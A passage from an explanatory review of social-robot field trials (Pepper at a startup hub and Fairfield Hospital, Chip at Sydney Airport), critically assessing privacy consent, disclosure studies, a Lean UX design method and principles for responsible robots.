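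Even without that test, the code is well justified. It gave 18 people access without storing their faces, and they would have deserved that choice even if, without the code, all of them would have reluctantly let their faces be stored.

However, the protection was incomplete. While Pepper was greeting a visitor, and before the visitor reached the consent form, its software was already comparing the visitor's face with those it had stored. The QR code therefore let people avoid having their faces stored, but not having them analysed. It is hard to see how a robot could recognise registered users on sight without examining everyone else too, so this is a problem for any robot that greets people by name. A robot could avoid it by waiting for the visitor to press a button, though that would make it somewhat less charming.

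Another problem was that the website let users edit or remove their profiles only after they had completed the online registration. 34 of the 78 people who gave their face data, the most sensitive item collected, never completed it. The university had promised to delete the data after the study, so the harm was probably small, but a commercial system that asked for faces before registration would collect them from many people who had no easy way to withdraw them.

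Among people who started with the robot, the choice of method made little difference to whether they finished. Of the 78 face users, 44 (56%) completed both steps, compared with 11 of the 18 QR users (61%), and a chi-square test gave p = 0.72. None of the three people who began on the website came to the robot to finish. The authors suggested that starting with the robot may work better, but acknowledged that three people were too few to support a strong conclusion.

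### Convenience, trust and jokes

The researchers asked people who completed both steps to fill in a survey. Only 31 did, and 28 of those had chosen face recognition, so the survey gives very little evidence about the people the QR code was meant for. Of those who used face recognition, 20 gave convenience or accessibility as a reason. The next most common reasons were novelty, with four mentions, and curiosity, with three. Two of the three QR users said they did not trust the system with their face. One worried about hackers and the other about "a service provider I can't fully trust".

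Respondents also rated how open they were with private information, from 1 ("very particular") to 5 ("very open"). Nineteen of the 31 chose 1 or 2, yet nearly all the respondents had given the robot their facial data. Tonkin and colleagues took this as a sign that the system had maintained contextual integrity for most people by matching their expectations of how information should flow.

That conclusion goes too far. Earlier in the paper, the authors wrote that social norms for the flow of information between people and robots do not exist yet, so a robot can hardly comply with them. A simpler explanation is that people who care about privacy will still trade some of it for convenience, as most of them said they had done.

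The setting must have helped too. The authors pointed out that participants knew they were dealing with a public university that was bound by ethics procedures and would delete their data afterwards. They also noted that phones and laptops had made face recognition familiar. A shop or bank that copied the system could not count on 76% of people giving it their face data.

Pepper also offered people almost nothing for registering. The team had planned services such as helping to arrange meetings and collecting survey answers for entrepreneurs, but none was ready, so registered users could only hear jokes and take selfies. The team suggested that this may have discouraged people from finishing the registration. Asking for personal data also fit poorly with their own principle that a system should collect only information relevant to its purpose, because Pepper did not need to identify people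 to tell them jokes. The lack of services makes the 78 more striking, since so many people provided their faces and got so little in return.

The survey complicates the 2018 finding that a notice improves the user experience. Respondents used positive adjectives 20 times and negative ones 11 times, but the most common adjective was "slow", with six mentions. Registration took up to five minutes, partly because the researchers insisted on giving everyone the full explanation. They noted that a commercial product would usually put those details behind a "more information" button. People may like brief notices but be annoyed by long ones, which would push designers towards notices too short to explain much.

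A robot could instead answer questions as they arise. *Investigating limits and effectiveness of privacy conversations* studied such exchanges with service robots in an office. It found them promising with either an embodied or a virtual agent, though limited by the technology.

### Warnings and control

Aryania, Huertas-Garcia and colleagues later tested whether a sterner message would make people more careful. In *Effects of privacy warning on the intention to disclose personal information*, more than 100 people interacted with a robot that either gave explicit privacy warnings or did not. The researchers expected the warnings to reduce disclosure, but overall disclosure did not differ significantly between the groups. People who received warnings gave more of the less sensitive information and accepted the robot more readily. These results are close to what the UTS team found with its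 notice.

In an earlier experiment by the same group, 6.2% of participants said beforehand they intended to share personal information with the robot, but 98% did. This gap is a reason to distrust studies that only ask people what they would tell a robot, including the lab's own online pilot.

Warnings do work in some other settings. Aryania and colleagues review experiments in which warnings reduced what people disclosed online, and protected driver's licence numbers more than email addresses. In one experiment, strong warnings worked better than weak ones, and requiring a click made both more effective, but the usual terms-of-service warning had no effect. The notices companies use may be too weak. With robots, the evidence if anything suggests the opposite effect. In a Japanese study they cite, notifications from a small robot made people more likely to permit the use of their data, and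 reminders improved people's understanding without making them feel significantly safer.

Giving people control over their data looks more promising than explaining more about how it is used. Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven (2025), in *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching*, showed 200 people online four videos of a coaching session. An on-screen robot had analysed data from the client's activity tracker and calendar, and told the human coach what it had inferred, including that a "date night" might have involved intimate activity. In some videos, the robot explained to the client beforehand what it had learned. In others, it asked the client whether it could share all of it, particular items or none. Viewers rated the robot's handling of privacy as significantly more appropriate, and trusted the robot more, when it asked permission. The explanation alone had no significant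 effect.

This supports the Startup Hub's decision to offer a choice, though the comparison is loose because the viewers were judging someone else's privacy in a two-minute video. The researchers also tested only four of the eight possible combinations of explanation, permission and proactive behaviour, so the apparent effect of asking permission could partly reflect an interaction between the other two.

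Companies have a commercial reason to offer such control, since Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux (2021) found that people were more willing to use a more privacy-friendly robot with the same functions. But a choice, like a notice, can reassure people. In the videos where the robot asked permission, the client always told it to share everything, so the coach still heard about the date night, yet viewers rated the robot's handling of privacy more highly. A real client could have refused, which a notice alone would not have allowed.

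## Giving directions and help: the airport and hospital trials

At the Startup Hub, Pepper asked people for images of their faces before it had anything useful to offer them. For its airport and hospital trials, the lab first looked for something people in the building needed, then asked whether a robot could provide it. In both places, people mainly needed help finding their way.

### Five days at Sydney Airport

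In August 2017 the Commonwealth Bank lent Chip to Air New Zealand for a five-day trial at Sydney Airport. Chip had done some similar work the previous December at Stockland's Merrylands centre, where, according to Computerworld, it guided shoppers to stores, advertised retailers' products and offered chocolates.

Chip worked at the airline's check-in counter and at selected departure gates. Passengers could hold a boarding pass up to its eyes, and it would tell them whether they were in the right place. They could also complete their check-in on the touch screen on its chest, the trade site Passenger Self Service reported. Judge told Computerworld that the team wanted to test whether Chip's guidance at check-in improved on signs and screens, and whether Chip could relax and entertain people waiting at the gate.

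The press reports do not mention whether an operator helped Chip. iTnews' *CBA loans its humanoid robot to Air New Zealand* said only that the robot appeared to be able to scan boarding passes. Scanning a printed code is easy to automate, but holding a conversation in a crowded terminal is much harder. Since the lab had teleoperated Chip for its active session in the shopping centre, the airport trial is weak evidence of what the robot could do unaided.

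There is also little evidence of how passengers responded. Tiziana Bianco, who managed the Commonwealth Bank's innovation labs, called the trial "a great example of why we invested in social robotics", but her comment appeared in the bank's release announcing the trial. *Design Methodology for the UX of HRI* (Tonkin, Vitale and colleagues, 2018) describes an exploratory field study, but its abstract gives no result for passengers' enjoyment.

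Five days would have been a short time to measure Chip's effect on passengers. Answers from passengers on the same flight are not independent, because a delay puts everyone at the gate in a bad mood. Suppose researchers had questioned 20 passengers on each of 40 flights, with Chip at the gate for half of the flights, and the correlation between answers from the same flight was 0.1. The 800 answers would then carry about as much information as 800 / (1 + 19 × 0.1), or 276, independent ones.

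Judge's comparison with signs and screens also omits the most informative alternative, a kiosk that could do the same boarding-pass check. Bianco argued that robots "bring to life" information that is dull on a screen. That may be true when a robot reassures a worried passenger, but passengers who checked in with Chip were still using a screen, mounted on its chest.

### From a need to a behaviour

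The trial's main product was a design method. Tonkin and colleagues wrote that industry wanted commercial uses for social robots, but HRI research offered no clear way to find uses that met people's needs or to ensure a good user experience (UX). They adapted Lean UX, a software design method that combines three practices. Design Thinking starts from users' needs, Lean Startup tests cheap early versions on real customers, and Agile development proceeds in short cycles.

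Designers using the method begin by studying a place and the people in it. They draw a journey map showing how one kind of user moves through the place and where things go wrong. At the airport, the team mapped a customer's journey through the lounge. The designers then choose an application that would meet a need, and state what it should improve so that a trial can prove them wrong. They plan what the robot will do and where it will stand, and assess what personal information it will collect. They then try a prototype on site, measure how people use it and feel about it, and decide whether to keep each function, drop it or try a different approach.

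In her thesis, Tonkin describes the seventh and eighth steps of the method as new and specific to HRI. A robot gives designers more to decide than an app does. Thompson, Candon and Vázquez (2025), in *The Social Context of Human-Robot Interactions*, identify the factors Tonkin's team considered, including the robot's shape, personality, voice, gestures and screen. The team also considered whether the user was a visitor or a staff member, and how loud the place was. These factors affect each other. If a gate lounge is too loud for speech, the robot has to communicate through its screen and gestures, and a chest screen is useful only to people standing in front of it.

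The boarding-pass check is a good example of a robot behaviour designed around a need. Air New Zealand's chief digital officer, Avi Golan, said that the airport had signs and instructions everywhere and that customers could feel overwhelmed. The partners have publicly described this need and the final behaviour, but the reasoning that links them here is a reconstruction. A sign shows every passenger the same list, so each has to search it for the relevant line. A robot can answer for one flight, but it has to know which one, and asking aloud is unreliable in a noisy hall. A camera can read the flight from the boarding pass. Passengers hold the pass up to Chip's eyes, where the cameras are, roughly as they would show it to a person. The pass also carries a name and a booking reference, so even this simple check needs the privacy assessment.

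The lab used the method again at the Startup Hub and, as a result, the team built the registration system before any services. Tonkin and colleagues explained in their 2019 paper that the QR code there was also a fallback for face recognition, letting in registered users whose faces Pepper failed to recognise.

A team from a university and a bank followed the method to put a robot to work in an international airport. One exploratory trial like this can show that the method is usable, but not that it is better than another method or common sense, because nobody designed a robot for the same airport without it. The team had also invented the method, so they knew anything that was missing from the written version. A fairer test would give several outside teams the same robot and building, but give the method to only half of them. Other publications had cited the 2018 paper 64 times by the end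 of 2024, which shows interest, but authors can cite a method without following it.

Researchers still seem to lack this kind of guidance. According to *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (2026), many of the difficulties of public trials are undocumented, so newcomers repeat avoidable mistakes. Its team drew on lessons from their own deployments to write the list, then refined it by interviewing six other researchers.

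### A hospital guide in five languages

The lab's hospital trial, which the press covered in March 2020, put a Pepper robot in the foyer of Fairfield Hospital in south-western Sydney. The hospital's general manager, Paul Crowe, said the partners had chosen Fairfield because the area is one of the most linguistically diverse in Australia. Pepper gave directions in English, Mandarin, Arabic, Vietnamese and Italian. The lab wrote 500,000 lines of code for the robot, according to iTnews' *Sydney hospital trials multilingual wayfinding robot*.

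The team examined the hospital's reception, café and renal dialysis unit before deciding to work on directions. For each area they drew an empathy map, a chart of what people there say, think, do and feel. They also made journey maps, brainstormed ideas, grouped them into themes and sketched the promising ones as storyboards. Williams told iTnews that finding the way was the hospital's "number one pain point", and that delayed and missed appointments added up. Security guards had told the team about people who arrived with a note, written in English by someone else, that described what was wrong with them. The person carrying the note might not know what it said.

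Programmers then worked on the robot inside the hospital, where a web dashboard on an iPad showed recognition errors. Pepper's tablet displayed the words the robot had recognized, so users could see when it had made a mistake.

Tonkin measured whether Pepper gave correct directions to the first place each person asked about, how long people spent with it and which languages they used. People rated the service by choosing an emoticon. She also compared the clarity of directions from Pepper, people and other technology, and looked at whether Pepper improved users' moods. The thesis abstract and the press coverage give no figures for any of these measures.

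She reported visitors and staff separately, which was sensible because staff mostly know their way around. A nurse who asks Pepper for the café may be testing it or passing the time. Mixing those questions with the visitors' would make it hard to tell how well Pepper helped people who were lost.

Williams chose the task largely because of late and missed appointments, but none of the measures she listed covers them. A visitor can receive correct directions, rate them highly and still take a wrong turn. Counting late arrivals at a few clinics before and during the trial would have tested the benefit more directly.

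Crowe said that "the robot is happy and friendly and everyone loves it". He also thought the trial supported the lab's research on trust. iTnews summarised that research as showing that, in the right circumstances, people trust social robots more than humans and tell them more. This overstates the research, because the lab's disclosure experiment compared the robot with a kiosk, not a human. Visitors could also be delighted to find a robot in the foyer without trusting it.

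Williams accepted that a kiosk could give the same information, but she preferred a robot because people notice a face almost instantly, and because turning and pointing help them understand and remember directions. The second reason is stronger for this task, since visitors can follow a robot that points down the correct corridor without mentally rotating a map. She also said that a person dedicated to giving directions would cost more than a robot. Whether this is true depends on how many hospitals share the cost of the software and how much attention the robot needs from staff.

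"A robot isn't going to judge you", she said, for being a woman, for your background or for arriving in gardening clothes. This could matter a great deal to someone who expects to be treated badly. But a robot can serve people unequally without judging them. If its speech recognition works better in English than in Vietnamese, Vietnamese speakers will get worse directions, so measuring its accuracy in each language is also a way to test its fairness. The Startup Hub trial had avoided this problem by admitting only adults who could communicate in English.

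Williams said that the robot could also translate, showing staff an English version of what a visitor was saying. This might help the people with the notes more than directions would, but mistranslating a symptom could do more harm than giving wrong directions.

She was less convincing on hygiene. She said that robots can't transmit disease, then described wiping Pepper down with alcohol after a child hugged it. A robot can't fall ill or cough on anyone, but people can pass germs to each other by touching it.

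Later trials of robot receptionists have remained small. *From Framework to Reliable Practice* (2025) describes a qualitative pilot in which an ARI robot presented study programmes and campus life in English and Norwegian in the reception area of a Norwegian university college. The pilot was designed to learn how users saw the robot rather than to measure its performance.

### Principles for responsible robots

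In her thesis, which Williams and Johnston supervised, Tonkin drew together the airport, Startup Hub and hospital trials. She used action design research, in which researchers build something for an organisation, study it in use and then generalise from what they learn. The resulting framework has three parts: a design process, a map of what a robot can do socially, physically and digitally, and a set of design principles.

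She used "socially responsible" to mean that an organisation deploying a robot should benefit society, as well as obeying privacy law and giving people a good experience. She adapted the form of her principles from a template by the information systems researcher Shirley Gregor and colleagues, in which each principle states who should do what, for which users and in which setting, and why it should work. Such a principle is easier to challenge than a slogan such as "respect privacy", because someone can check whether the stated action had the stated effect.

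Under the framework, designers should also trace where information flows and consider seven types of privacy identified by Rachel Finn and colleagues: privacy of a person's body, behaviour, communications, data and image, thoughts and feelings, location, and associations with others. The list is useful because most privacy notices cover only data.

Pepper's tablet at Fairfield displays what the robot has heard, so users can catch its mistakes. But if a visitor asks for the renal dialysis unit, the screen may also show a stranger in the foyer why that visitor has come. A promise to delete data would not prevent this, because it can happen without the robot storing anything. A designer could show the words only briefly, or turn the robot so that its screen faces away from the queue.

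Tonkin based the principles on what her team learned at particular sites, where the team also helped design each robot application. The principles are therefore grounded in practice, but other people need to test them at a different site.

### Moving among passengers

Chip and Pepper mainly dealt with people who approached them, but a robot that drives through a terminal all day also has to deal with everyone else. For *Walking with Robots* (2026), Brown, Pelikan and Broth filmed six hours of two cleaning systems at work in a large European airport. The robots mopped the floors daily, while human cleaners did the areas under the benches and sometimes went over the robots' work again. The researchers looked for moments of trouble, so their videos show what kinds of difficulty occur but not how often.

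They found three main kinds of problem. The first concerns where people are going. When a robot stops suddenly, a person nearby may also stop, unsure whether it is giving way. If both then start moving at once, they may both stop again. Brown and colleagues call this the halting problem, and a robot can cause it even if it avoids every collision. The second concerns who is with whom. Pedestrians avoid walking through a group, and can see that a parent and child are together even when they are some distance apart, but the robots failed to recognize such groups. The third concerns what a place is for. Standing in front of a counter means something different from standing behind it, which a robot will miss if it treats the floor as one flat area.

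Tonkin's method requires choosing the robot's position in advance, which avoids some of this trouble if the robot stays in one place. It does not help a robot that leads visitors down a corridor, which may be why pointing is an attractive way for a hospital robot to give directions.

The cleaning robots are also a problem for Williams's 2012 prediction that people would not accept robots without social skill. They disrupt the people around them, yet the airport uses them every day, and passengers step aside. But the airport decides whether to keep the robots, and passengers have little choice about walking around them. Passengers can ignore a robot whose job is to talk to them, so her prediction may still hold for robots like Chip and Pepper. Brown and colleagues also cite a study from Tallinn in which passers-by freed delivery robots from the snow, apparently encouraged by how cute the robots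 were, which fits Williams's later view that robots need to win people's help.
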